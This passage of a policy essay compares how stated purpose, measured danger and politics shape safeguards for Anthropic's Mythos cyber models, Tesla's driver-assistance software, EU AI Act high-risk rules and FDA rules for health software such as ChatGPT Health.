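| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

Each tier includes newer Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. An independent researcher with a paid Claude subscription can apply for Defense Access by proving their identity and describing their work, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days. Six months earlier, Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to organisations it selected.

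Red Team Access requires much more evidence. Depending on the applicant, this might include professional certificates, a past test report or proof that a system's owner authorised the test. Organisations must also use background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. These requirements protect against stolen accounts and dishonest employees, the main weaknesses of relying on a list of trusted partners.

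A customer's description of its work now helps determine which safeguards apply. A firm that says it defends hospitals may get fewer blocks than one that says nothing. However, Anthropic asks for proof and can withdraw access, so a better description alone won't be enough for someone who wants to attack a hospital. All three tiers also prohibit extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

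A security purpose doesn't automatically bring fewer controls, since Anthropic doesn't treat all security purposes as defence. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* said the company was more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because these applicants might pass on the model's abilities or use them for something else.

### Framing, measured danger or politics

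Framing could explain some of these differences. Anthropic warned about Mythos-class models and restricted them, while OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 as a tool for work and released it. Anthropic's warnings may also have encouraged the government to treat a problem with Fable 5 as a national security threat. No similar order stopped the sale of GPT-5.5, even though Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could produce the same answers.

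But framing doesn't explain why Fable 5's classifiers blocked many more harmless requests than GPT-5.5's. Both companies sold these models to the public for coding and office work, and both warned about hacking. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 and its greater caution about releasing the model explain the difference better. Anthropic presented Mythos 5 as a model for security work, but lifted the cybersecurity safeguards only for organisations it had chosen to trust.

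The measured danger of Mythos Preview explains the April restriction better. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of flaws before announcing it, and outside tests later confirmed that its exploit skills were well ahead of the trend. The company's warnings also came before the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported that a draft post leaked in March called the model "far ahead" of others in cyber capabilities. This is consistent with the tests leading to both the warning and the restriction, although Anthropic has not published the internal record that would show which came first.

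The release of Fable 5 is consistent with this explanation. Its underlying model was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. The danger depended on both the model and its safeguards, so better safeguards could justify a wider release even of a more capable model.

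Commercial strategy probably affected the timing. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before Fable 5's launch. GPT-5.5 had also shown that a competitor was closer than Anthropic expected. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, which made a wide release more practical. Anthropic said it released Fable 5 because it was more confident in the safeguards. These explanations can all be true, and the company did accept many false alarms to release the model sooner.

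Politics helps most in explaining the June order. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and in April the White House had reportedly urged the company not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling Anthropic out. But OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners in late June, at the administration's request. This weakens the idea that the government was only punishing Anthropic, although asking a company to delay a launch is milder than forcing a product off the market.

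Measured danger best explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and put strong classifiers on Fable 5, and the expected user best explains why Mythos 5 had fewer classifiers. The export-control order is harder to explain by measured danger alone, because weaker models could reproduce all the findings that were made public. If officials had stronger evidence, publishing a summary would have helped to show whether they were responding to the model, to Anthropic's warnings about it, or to Anthropic itself.

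## Driver assistance and driverless cars

Anthropic chose the safeguards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 itself. For cars that drive themselves some or all of the time, the law sets many of the safeguards, based on a classification that the carmaker helps to choose. Tesla sells cars that can steer, brake and change lanes while the owner watches the road. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. California classifies Tesla's system as driver assistance and Waymo's taxis as autonomous vehicles, which need a special permit.

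"Driver assistance" resembles a productivity framing because it presents the system as help for someone who is still driving. If framing decides safeguards, a maker should face fewer duties for a system it describes this way than for a similar one it describes as a replacement for the driver.

### How the maker's intention sets the level

Engineers and lawmakers usually classify these systems by the six levels defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

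| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, responds to hazards and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing while the system is on |
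| 5 | The same, wherever a typical driver could go | Nothing while the system is on |

The main legal boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system might handle nearly every turn of a trip, but it still counts as driver support if its design relies on a person to watch the road.

No test can settle a system's level. SAE International explains that the level reflects the manufacturer's design intention and the instructions it gives users. A driver who ignores the road while using a Level 2 system still has the role of driver, because the classification depends on what the manufacturer expects people to do.

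The standard limits the maker's choice. A prototype that its maker intends to be Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, so a company can't properly call an unfinished driverless car "driver assistance" just because someone is sitting behind the wheel. Makers also normally base the level on what they know from design and testing. But a regulator who wants to check what the maker intended has to rely largely on the company's own account.

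### What each class triggers in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026. In a briefing, the California State Assembly (2026) called them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer has to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars. The manufacturer also has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

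Earlier rules required companies with testing permits to report disengagements, the times when automated driving stopped and a person took over. The 2026 rules focus on other measures, such as system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles.

The rules also set training and licensing standards for the remote staff that driverless cars need, and require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that California's Public Utilities Commission sets separate requirements for taxi services such as Waymo's.

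| | Level 2 car with its owner driving, such as a Tesla | Level 4 design in testing, with a safety driver | Driverless taxi, such as Waymo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The owner | A test driver | Nobody in the car |
| California autonomous vehicle permit | None | Testing permit | Deployment permit, plus Public Utilities Commission requirements |
| Reports to the DMV under these rules | None | Collisions, miles driven and system failures, among others | The same kinds of data |
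| State standards for remote staff | None | Apply if the company uses them | Apply |
| Federal crash reports | Serious crashes | Serious crashes and many minor ones | Serious crashes and many minor ones |

The Level 2 car and the test car make the most informative comparison because both have a person at the wheel. The test driver works under a permit, while the Tesla owner drives without one and may have no special training. The maker's intention can explain this difference, but the presence of a human supervisor can't.

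A regulator can also withdraw a permit quickly. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports that in 2023 the DMV pulled the licence of Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Tesla has long held a California permit to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, but its customers needed no permit to use Autopilot or FSD, so the DMV could not stop them by withdrawing one. Instead, the DMV's case against Tesla's marketing threatened the company's general licences to make and sell cars.

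### One product with two descriptions

Tesla introduced the name Autopilot in 2014 and Full Self-Driving (FSD) in 2016. From May 2021, its website described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted Level 5 ability by the end of that year.

Tesla described the software much more modestly to the DMV. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a November 2020 letter in which the company listed things its test software could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and road debris. The DMV then asked which of these limitations would remain in the final version of City Streets, the FSD feature for driving in towns. Tesla answered on December 28 that it did not expect improvements that would shift responsibility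 for the whole driving task to the system. The Deep Dive quotes Tesla's conclusion that the final release would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature.

This answer mattered because of SAE's rule about prototypes. If Tesla had intended City Streets to become a driverless system, the cars testing it would have counted as autonomous vehicles and needed a permit. Because Tesla intended it to remain driver assistance, its customers could test it on public roads without a permit.

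According to the DMV's notes of a call on March 9, 2021, in California DMV's *Public Records Act Request 21-01543* (2021), the test involved 824 cars in 37 states, and 71 of the participants did not work for Tesla. Tesla had called each participant to explain the system's limits, but it was preparing a video for the next 800 or so. It also planned to vet them using insurance data on their driving. Tesla recorded video when the system failed or switched off, events that one of its engineers called disengagements. These were real safeguards, but Tesla could change them as it liked.

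On the same call, the DMV asked the engineer about Musk's prediction. According to the notes, he replied that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. To reach a higher level, a car would have to travel one or two million miles between driver interventions. The DMV's follow-up letter warned that public misunderstanding of the technology could have "tragic consequences".

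Tesla could reply that the two descriptions concerned different things, since a company can sell a Level 2 feature while hoping to build a Level 5 system later. But customers bought the feature under a name that described the later system, and Tesla told them less about the current one than it told the regulator. InsideEVs reports that in September 2019 Tesla removed from its support page a statement that Autopilot was Level 2, though the reason was unclear.

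The argument over the Level 2 classification continued after the DMV accepted it early on. In December 2021, a letter to the department's director, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing* (2021), described videos in which only swift action by the driver seemed to prevent a collision, though the writer could not confirm that the videos were authentic. The following month, the DMV was reconsidering its decision not to regulate the test software, as Hawkins reported in *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos*, but the classification remained in place.

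This case supports the idea that a maker's description of a product can affect its safeguards through the law, but only Tesla's description to the regulator had that effect. A researcher who classified the product by its advertised name would have expected the duties that apply to driverless cars. Laws on other products also rely on the maker's stated purpose, but differ in how much weight they give advertising.

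### Federal crash reports and their limits

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports for both classes under a standing order from 2021. A company has to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. The 30-second window keeps these crashes in the data even if the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment.

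Companies report a crash involving a Level 2 system only if it was serious, for example if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian. For automated driving systems, meaning Level 3 or above, they also report crashes that only damaged property.

NHTSA eased the order in June 2025. Driverless car companies no longer have to report crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, according to ASA, a trade group for repair shops. The agency's chief counsel said companies could now "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). The government thus reduced the duties of driverless car companies, the more strictly regulated class, to promote the industry, while still describing the order as a safety measure. The order was due to expire in April 2026, but NHTSA has filed paperwork to continue collecting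 reports under the amended version.

The different reporting rules make raw crash counts misleading. Suppose a driver-assistance fleet and a driverless fleet both have two crashes per million miles, and one crash in ten is serious. The driver-assistance fleet travels 500 million miles and has 1,000 crashes, but its maker reports only the 100 serious ones. The driverless fleet travels 50 million miles and has 100 crashes, all damaging enough to report, so both fleets have 100 reported crashes.

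Both companies report 100 crashes, but the driverless fleet drove only a tenth as far. Dividing by miles makes the comparison more misleading, because the driverless fleet then seems to crash ten times as often. To find that the fleets are equally safe, a researcher has to compare the same kinds of crashes per mile. Even then, highway and city miles may carry different risks.

NHTSA also warns that totals in its charts can exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same one. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in the federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. A report that the system was on also doesn't show that it caused the crash.

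### Recalls, investigations and the names

Driver assistance carries lighter duties, but regulators still acted against Tesla after its cars crashed. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla added warnings and checks through a software update. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

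In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating FSD after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of them fatal. The agency had learned of all four through its standing order. A year later, it also began investigating cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* reported that the later investigation covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) shows that the agency was still seeking information from Tesla that December.

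This sequence fits the first-defaults claim fairly well. Tesla had few special duties when it put its system on the road, and regulators demanded more after crashes. But NHTSA can investigate defects in any car, so these corrections did not depend on anyone reclassifying the system.

California's case over the names moved more slowly. The California DMV dates its formal accusations to November 2023, but the dispute probably began earlier, because the DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* mentions a licence due to expire in October 2022. Tesla argued that the DMV had known about both names from the start and that the case violated the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

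An administrative judge rejected Tesla's position after a hearing in July 2025. Electrek reports that the judge considered surveys of how people understood the marketing and did not find "Autopilot" "unambiguously false". The judge still concluded that both names were misleading, and the DMV adopted that conclusion in December. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says the judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and said it would suspend sales if Tesla did not deal with the word "Autopilot" within 60 days.

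The DMV announced on February 17, 2026, that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Four days before the announcement, it sued to overturn the decision, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. ArcaMax reports that Tesla wants the right to use the old names again. There is no known ruling in the suit.

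In a separate case, customers accused Tesla of misleading them about its cars' ability to drive themselves. A federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that they could not sue as a group because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, they had not proved that everyone in the group saw the same statement about the cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false, and the customers have asked the full court to review the ruling.

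The new names are a small test of the strong claim. Tesla changed how it described the product to customers, but the system stayed at Level 2 and still needed no autonomous vehicle permit. A clearer name might make some drivers more careful, which would be a modest safeguard, but the renaming did not bring the testing or reporting duties that apply to driverless cars.

### Whether human supervision works

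The best defence of the lighter rules is that a human supervisor can correct the software's mistakes, for example by braking for an ambulance it failed to detect. A driverless car has no such person, so it makes sense for its operator to employ remote staff and plan for emergencies. On this view, the rules differ because the cars work differently, and "driver assistance" is an accurate description.

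A carmaker can't always choose how to describe its software. Tesla began using its newest car, the Cybercab, commercially in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla could hardly call its software driver assistance. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announced an examination of how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), an October notice about a complaint, describes Tesla's robotaxis as running an automated driving system, the class that covers Waymo's taxis.

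The defence is weaker if people supervise badly. NHTSA's conclusion behind the 2023 recall is evidence that many drivers needed more help to stay attentive. In its inquiry into the four crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA said drivers may not have known that it was up to them to judge when conditions were suitable for FSD, or may not have fully understood what the system could do. If so, they might have watched the road and still trusted the car for too long.

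Training doesn't solve the problem completely. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its paid safety driver had been looking at a phone. But supervision evidently works sometimes, since drivers in the videos sent to the DMV appeared to prevent several collisions. Crash reports can't show how often this happens because they don't include collisions that drivers prevent.

Better software may also make supervision harder, much as Claude Code users paid less attention after many harmless requests. Suppose a driver travels 12,000 miles a year and has to correct the car once every 1,000 miles. If the driver misses one in ten of those 12 corrections, the car makes 1.2 uncorrected mistakes a year. Now suppose an improved system needs correcting only once a year, but the driver has come to trust it and misses half of those corrections. The car then makes 0.5 uncorrected mistakes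 a year, so the driver and car together are only 2.4 times as safe, even though the software is 12 times as reliable.

The numbers are invented. Real ones would require knowing how often drivers of Level 2 cars intervene and how often they should have. Tesla was collecting some of this information in 2021, but California's reporting rules for autonomous vehicles did not apply to Tesla because it expected the driver to supervise.

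## Intended purpose in the EU AI Act and US medical device law

Tesla's customers could test its software without a permit because Tesla told the regulator that it intended to sell driver assistance. The European Union's AI Act and US medical device law also rely on the maker's stated purpose, and they cover far more products. Under either law, a company that builds two products on the same model can have many legal duties for one and almost none for the other.

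### How the AI Act decides what is high-risk

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, exempting those built only for military, defence or national security purposes. It bans a few uses and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. For some other systems, it requires only disclosure, such as informing chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. It leaves the rest unregulated.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or because its maker intends it for a use on the Act's list. The list covers certain uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. In employment, for example, it includes software that filters job applications but not software that books meeting rooms.

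The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, specifies in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. A use that the provider advertises therefore counts even if the manual describes a more limited one.

The Act makes exceptions for systems on the list that pose no significant risk and do one of four limited jobs:

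- Carry out a narrow procedural task.
- Improve work that a person has already finished.
- Point out where decisions depart from an earlier pattern, for a person to review.
- Prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The provider judges for itself whether an exception applies, and must document its reasons before it sells the system. No exception applies if the system profiles people, which means it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

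### An office assistant that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells an assistant that drafts emails, summarises documents and organises files. A retailer's personnel manager uploads 400 applications for 10 jobs and asks the assistant to rank the applicants.

If the software company's website had suggested using the assistant to shortlist candidates, recruitment would be part of the assistant's intended purpose. The company would then have to manage the assistant's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and, before selling it, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements.

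If the company never mentioned recruitment, the retailer has changed the purpose, and the Act can treat the retailer as the provider. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that businesses take on a provider's obligations when they repurpose someone else's system for a high-risk use. It is less clear how authorities would treat a manager who did this only once.

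The retailer would struggle to carry out these duties because it didn't build the assistant and can't inspect its training data. The Act requires the software company to cooperate and hand over information unless it clearly told customers not to turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The company can therefore leave the retailer with nearly all of the work by adding one sentence to its terms of use. If 200 retailers ignored that sentence, each would have to do its own assessment, whereas the software company could have done one for all of them.

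The retailer might argue that the ranking only prepares for a manager's decision. That argument would probably fail, because scoring people on their suitability for a job is profiling. It would also be inaccurate if the manager read only the top 40 applications, because the assistant would in effect have rejected the other 360 people. Copying each applicant's phone number into a spreadsheet is much more likely to count as a narrow procedural task.

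The high-risk duties in this example do not apply yet. Amendments to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for recruitment and the other listed uses by 16 months, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* gives the current dates.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans |
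| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans; transparency rules for AI-generated content from systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, including recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that EU law already regulates |

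One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow. They published the first standard in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", since they mostly bought the EU more time.

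### Rules that follow the model

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, differently. A model falls into this class if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of how its developer markets it. The developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The testing must include attacking the model as an adversary would. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

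By a common rule of thumb, this number is about six times the model's parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold even if the model is renamed an office assistant. With 100 billion parameters and the same training data, it would need about 6 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold.

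The threshold is only a rough guide to danger, so a developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. It is also little help in predicting the harm in the office example. A small model could rank older applicants unfairly, and tests of a large model for catastrophic risks might miss the same fault. Developers can't avoid capability rules as easily by rewording a description, but purpose rules make it easier to identify the people a particular use could hurt.

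### Intended use in US device law

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Device makers may have to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), submit the product for review before selling it, follow quality rules and report problems.

In 2016, Congress excluded software from the medical device rules if it is intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA chooses not to enforce those rules for other low-risk wellness products, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. FDA's policy, *General Wellness* (2026), revised on January 6, gives examples of claims that it covers and claims that it does not.

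| Wellness claim | Medical claim |
|---|---|
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help with "living well with anxiety" | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Assists with weight loss goals | Treats or diagnoses obesity |
| Improves concentration | Diagnoses or treats autism |

FDA specifies some of the wording. A wellness product that mentions a chronic disease has to claim that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. A maker could take on a set of legal duties by changing a few words on an app's website, without changing the code. This is about as close as any case comes to the strong claim that framing decides safeguards, although it concerns only institutional safeguards.

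A product can make a wellness claim and still fall outside FDA's wellness policy. FDA gives the example of a wearable glucose sensor whose maker sells it for nutrition and tells diabetics not to use it. The claim qualifies as wellness, but the sensor's tiny needles pierce the skin, so the product is not low-risk and the policy does not cover it. FDA also excludes any technology that might endanger people without specific controls. That might include software that gives bad advice, but FDA's examples are physical hazards such as lasers, sunlamps and implants.

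Congress also excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated January 29, it must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
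- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of mainly relying on the software.

An earlier revision, which FDA issued on January 6, mainly changed how the agency treats software that offers a single recommendation, and the later version kept this change. FDA considers such software too directive to meet the third criterion, but it will no longer enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software can suggest one antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

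The exclusion depends on what the software does as well as what its maker calls it. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can be excluded from the device rules, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't, because a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning.

Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA had softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. Gonzalez and Newberger thought it unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that FDA made such changes to both policies without asking for public comment.

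The decision-support exclusion covers only software for health care professionals. FDA says software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device, though the agency may choose not to enforce the rules for some of this software.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after FDA revised both policies. The product is a separate area of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI had been working with physicians for two years, so it can't have been a reaction to the new policies.

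OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes ChatGPT Health as a way to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance. The company says the product supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Information Age's *Would You Trust ChatGPT with Your Medical Data* reported that the marketing also showed people asking how to relieve symptoms. Futurism called the disclaimer "ludicrously self-defeating" for a product that reads medical records.

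If ChatGPT Health is not a device, OpenAI doesn't have to register it, submit it for review before release, follow the device quality rules or report injuries to FDA. The launch post doesn't mention FDA or explain which exclusion might apply. Whether ChatGPT Health is a device probably depends on the use, and the table gives a likely reading of FDA's policies.

| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Comparing insurance plans | Not a medical purpose |
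| Suggesting workouts or meals | Wellness |
| Explaining a trend in cholesterol results | Unclear: it may fall short of diagnosis, but the exclusion for decision support covers only professionals |
| Telling someone how urgently to see a doctor | Closest to a device, because the wellness policy rules out prompts for specific clinical action |

The last row shows a drawback of the wellness policy, which gives companies that want to stay within it a reason to make their warnings vaguer. OpenAI says physicians helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician, which is a valuable safeguard. But a wellness product may suggest only in general terms that seeing a professional could help, without naming a disease or calling a reading abnormal.

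ChatGPT Health launched with other safeguards. OpenAI stores Health conversations separately, adds extra encryption and does not use them to train its main models. It first gave access to a small group from a waiting list. More than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times, and OpenAI evaluated the model on HealthBench, a test it created with physicians. The disclaimer may therefore have spared OpenAI the institutional safeguards without weakening the others, but OpenAI chose the test and judged the results itself.

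Later in 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots did not fall under FDA's authority. A spokesperson for the US health department said FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considered health advice from commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

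One concern is that people use general chatbots for medical purposes regardless of how the chatbots are labelled. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, experts worried about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for mental health support. One study found that nearly a quarter of large language model users had done so. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* adds that consumers may not be able to tell a regulated device from a wellness app.

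OpenAI's own rules don't clarify the boundary. Around the time of that meeting, Law360 reported that the company's usage policy prohibited using its products for medical advice. Yet a person who asks ChatGPT Health to explain a worrying blood test would reasonably call the answer medical advice.

### The case for rules based on purpose

The best argument for these rules is that the same tool can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Suppose a wristband always reads blood pressure 15 points too low. A runner who only wants to know whether her blood pressure is falling from month to month is barely affected, because the error is the same each time. A patient who uses the reading to decide whether to take a pill could be seriously harmed. If every wristband needed full medical review, the runner would have to pay for protection that mainly benefits the patient.

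The obvious objection is that makers can avoid the rules by how they describe a product's purpose. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies concentrate on uses that don't trigger the device rules, such as administrative work.

That isn't necessarily evasion. If a company drops a diagnostic feature and sells a scheduling tool instead, the law has led it to make a safer product. But if it keeps the feature and deletes the word "diagnosis", patients face the same danger with less oversight. A regulator therefore has to compare what the product does before and after the change, as well as the two descriptions.

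A disclaimer also prevents a company from advertising that its product diagnoses disease. This restriction matters much more to a start-up that sells only a diagnostic app than to OpenAI, because more than 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Rules that depend on a company's claims are probably weakest for general products that people already trust with medical questions.

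### Safeguards against clever wording

In both legal systems, a product's intended purpose depends on more than the official statement of purpose. Sales materials also count under the AI Act, and FDA considers a product's advertising, user interface and functions. Under the revised wellness policy, a product loses its wellness status if it is described as "medical or clinical grade", gives treatment guidance or is presented as a substitute for an authorised device.

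The AI Act also requires providers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only if their system is already classified as high-risk. The company behind the office assistant could probably foresee that some customers would use it to rank job applicants, yet that alone would not put the assistant on the high-risk list. A rule that also classified systems by foreseeable use would cover this case, but it could make almost every general assistant high-risk.

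FDA is considering looking more closely at what AI products actually do. It published a discussion paper on this in August 2026. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the approach would rate a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, and a suggestion of hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer count as less directive.

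This would make disclaimers less useful, but only for products that already count as devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the general approach but asked FDA not to extend it to tools outside the legal definition of a device. FDA says on the page for its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing a policy change, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

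Generative AI also makes a stated purpose less informative, because a chatbot will answer questions its maker never planned for. For example, a conversation can begin with a question about sleep and end with one about changing a prescription. RAPS's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Framework for Regulating GenAI Devices* reports that FDA's paper lists uncertainty about the limits of intended use among the risks of generative AI devices.

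There are few enforcement actions to draw on. National Law Review discusses a letter about a consumer product's "medical grade" insights as an example of how claims and presentation can turn a wellness product into a medical device. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general announced an investigation into chatbots marketed as mental health tools. Both actions concerned companies' claims, so they offer little guidance on a company that words its claims carefully while its product gives much the same advice. The AI Act's high-risk rules can't provide guidance until December 2027 at the earliest.

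## National security as a reason for fewer limits

Under the EU AI Act and US device law, a maker's stated purpose can add or remove legal duties. A national security purpose can remove nearly all of them, which is evidence against the view that capabilities introduced in terms of security get stronger controls. People who describe an AI system as a threat want to keep others from using it, while those who describe it as a means of security usually want to use it themselves, and safeguards may get in their way.

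Within three months, the US government both explored using Anthropic's Mythos models and restricted access to them. In April 2026, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5. The models had similar abilities, so the main difference was who would use them.

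### Security exceptions in the AI Act

The AI Act has three exceptions that concern security or safety.

| Exception | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Military, defence and national security | Any AI system, free of the Act's duties | The system serves only these purposes |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes | National law permits it; a court or independent authority approves each use; police assess the effects on people's rights and register the system |
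| Emotion recognition at work | Inferring workers' emotions for medical or safety reasons | Employers tell the workers; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 |

The first exception is the broadest and covers private contractors as well as armies, but it ends when the purpose changes. If an army lends its image-analysis system to the police, the Act applies to the police's use. A company that sells one product to both civilian and military customers also has to comply. Framing may not be the main reason for this exception, since the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Lawmakers also thought international law was a better way to regulate lethal force.

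Policing stays within the Act, and many police uses are on its high-risk list. The Act generally bans live face recognition by police in public, with narrow exceptions. A listed crime qualifies only if its maximum sentence is at least four years, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Lawmakers treated live face recognition as both a threat to the public and a way to protect it, and placed more conditions on it than on most AI products.

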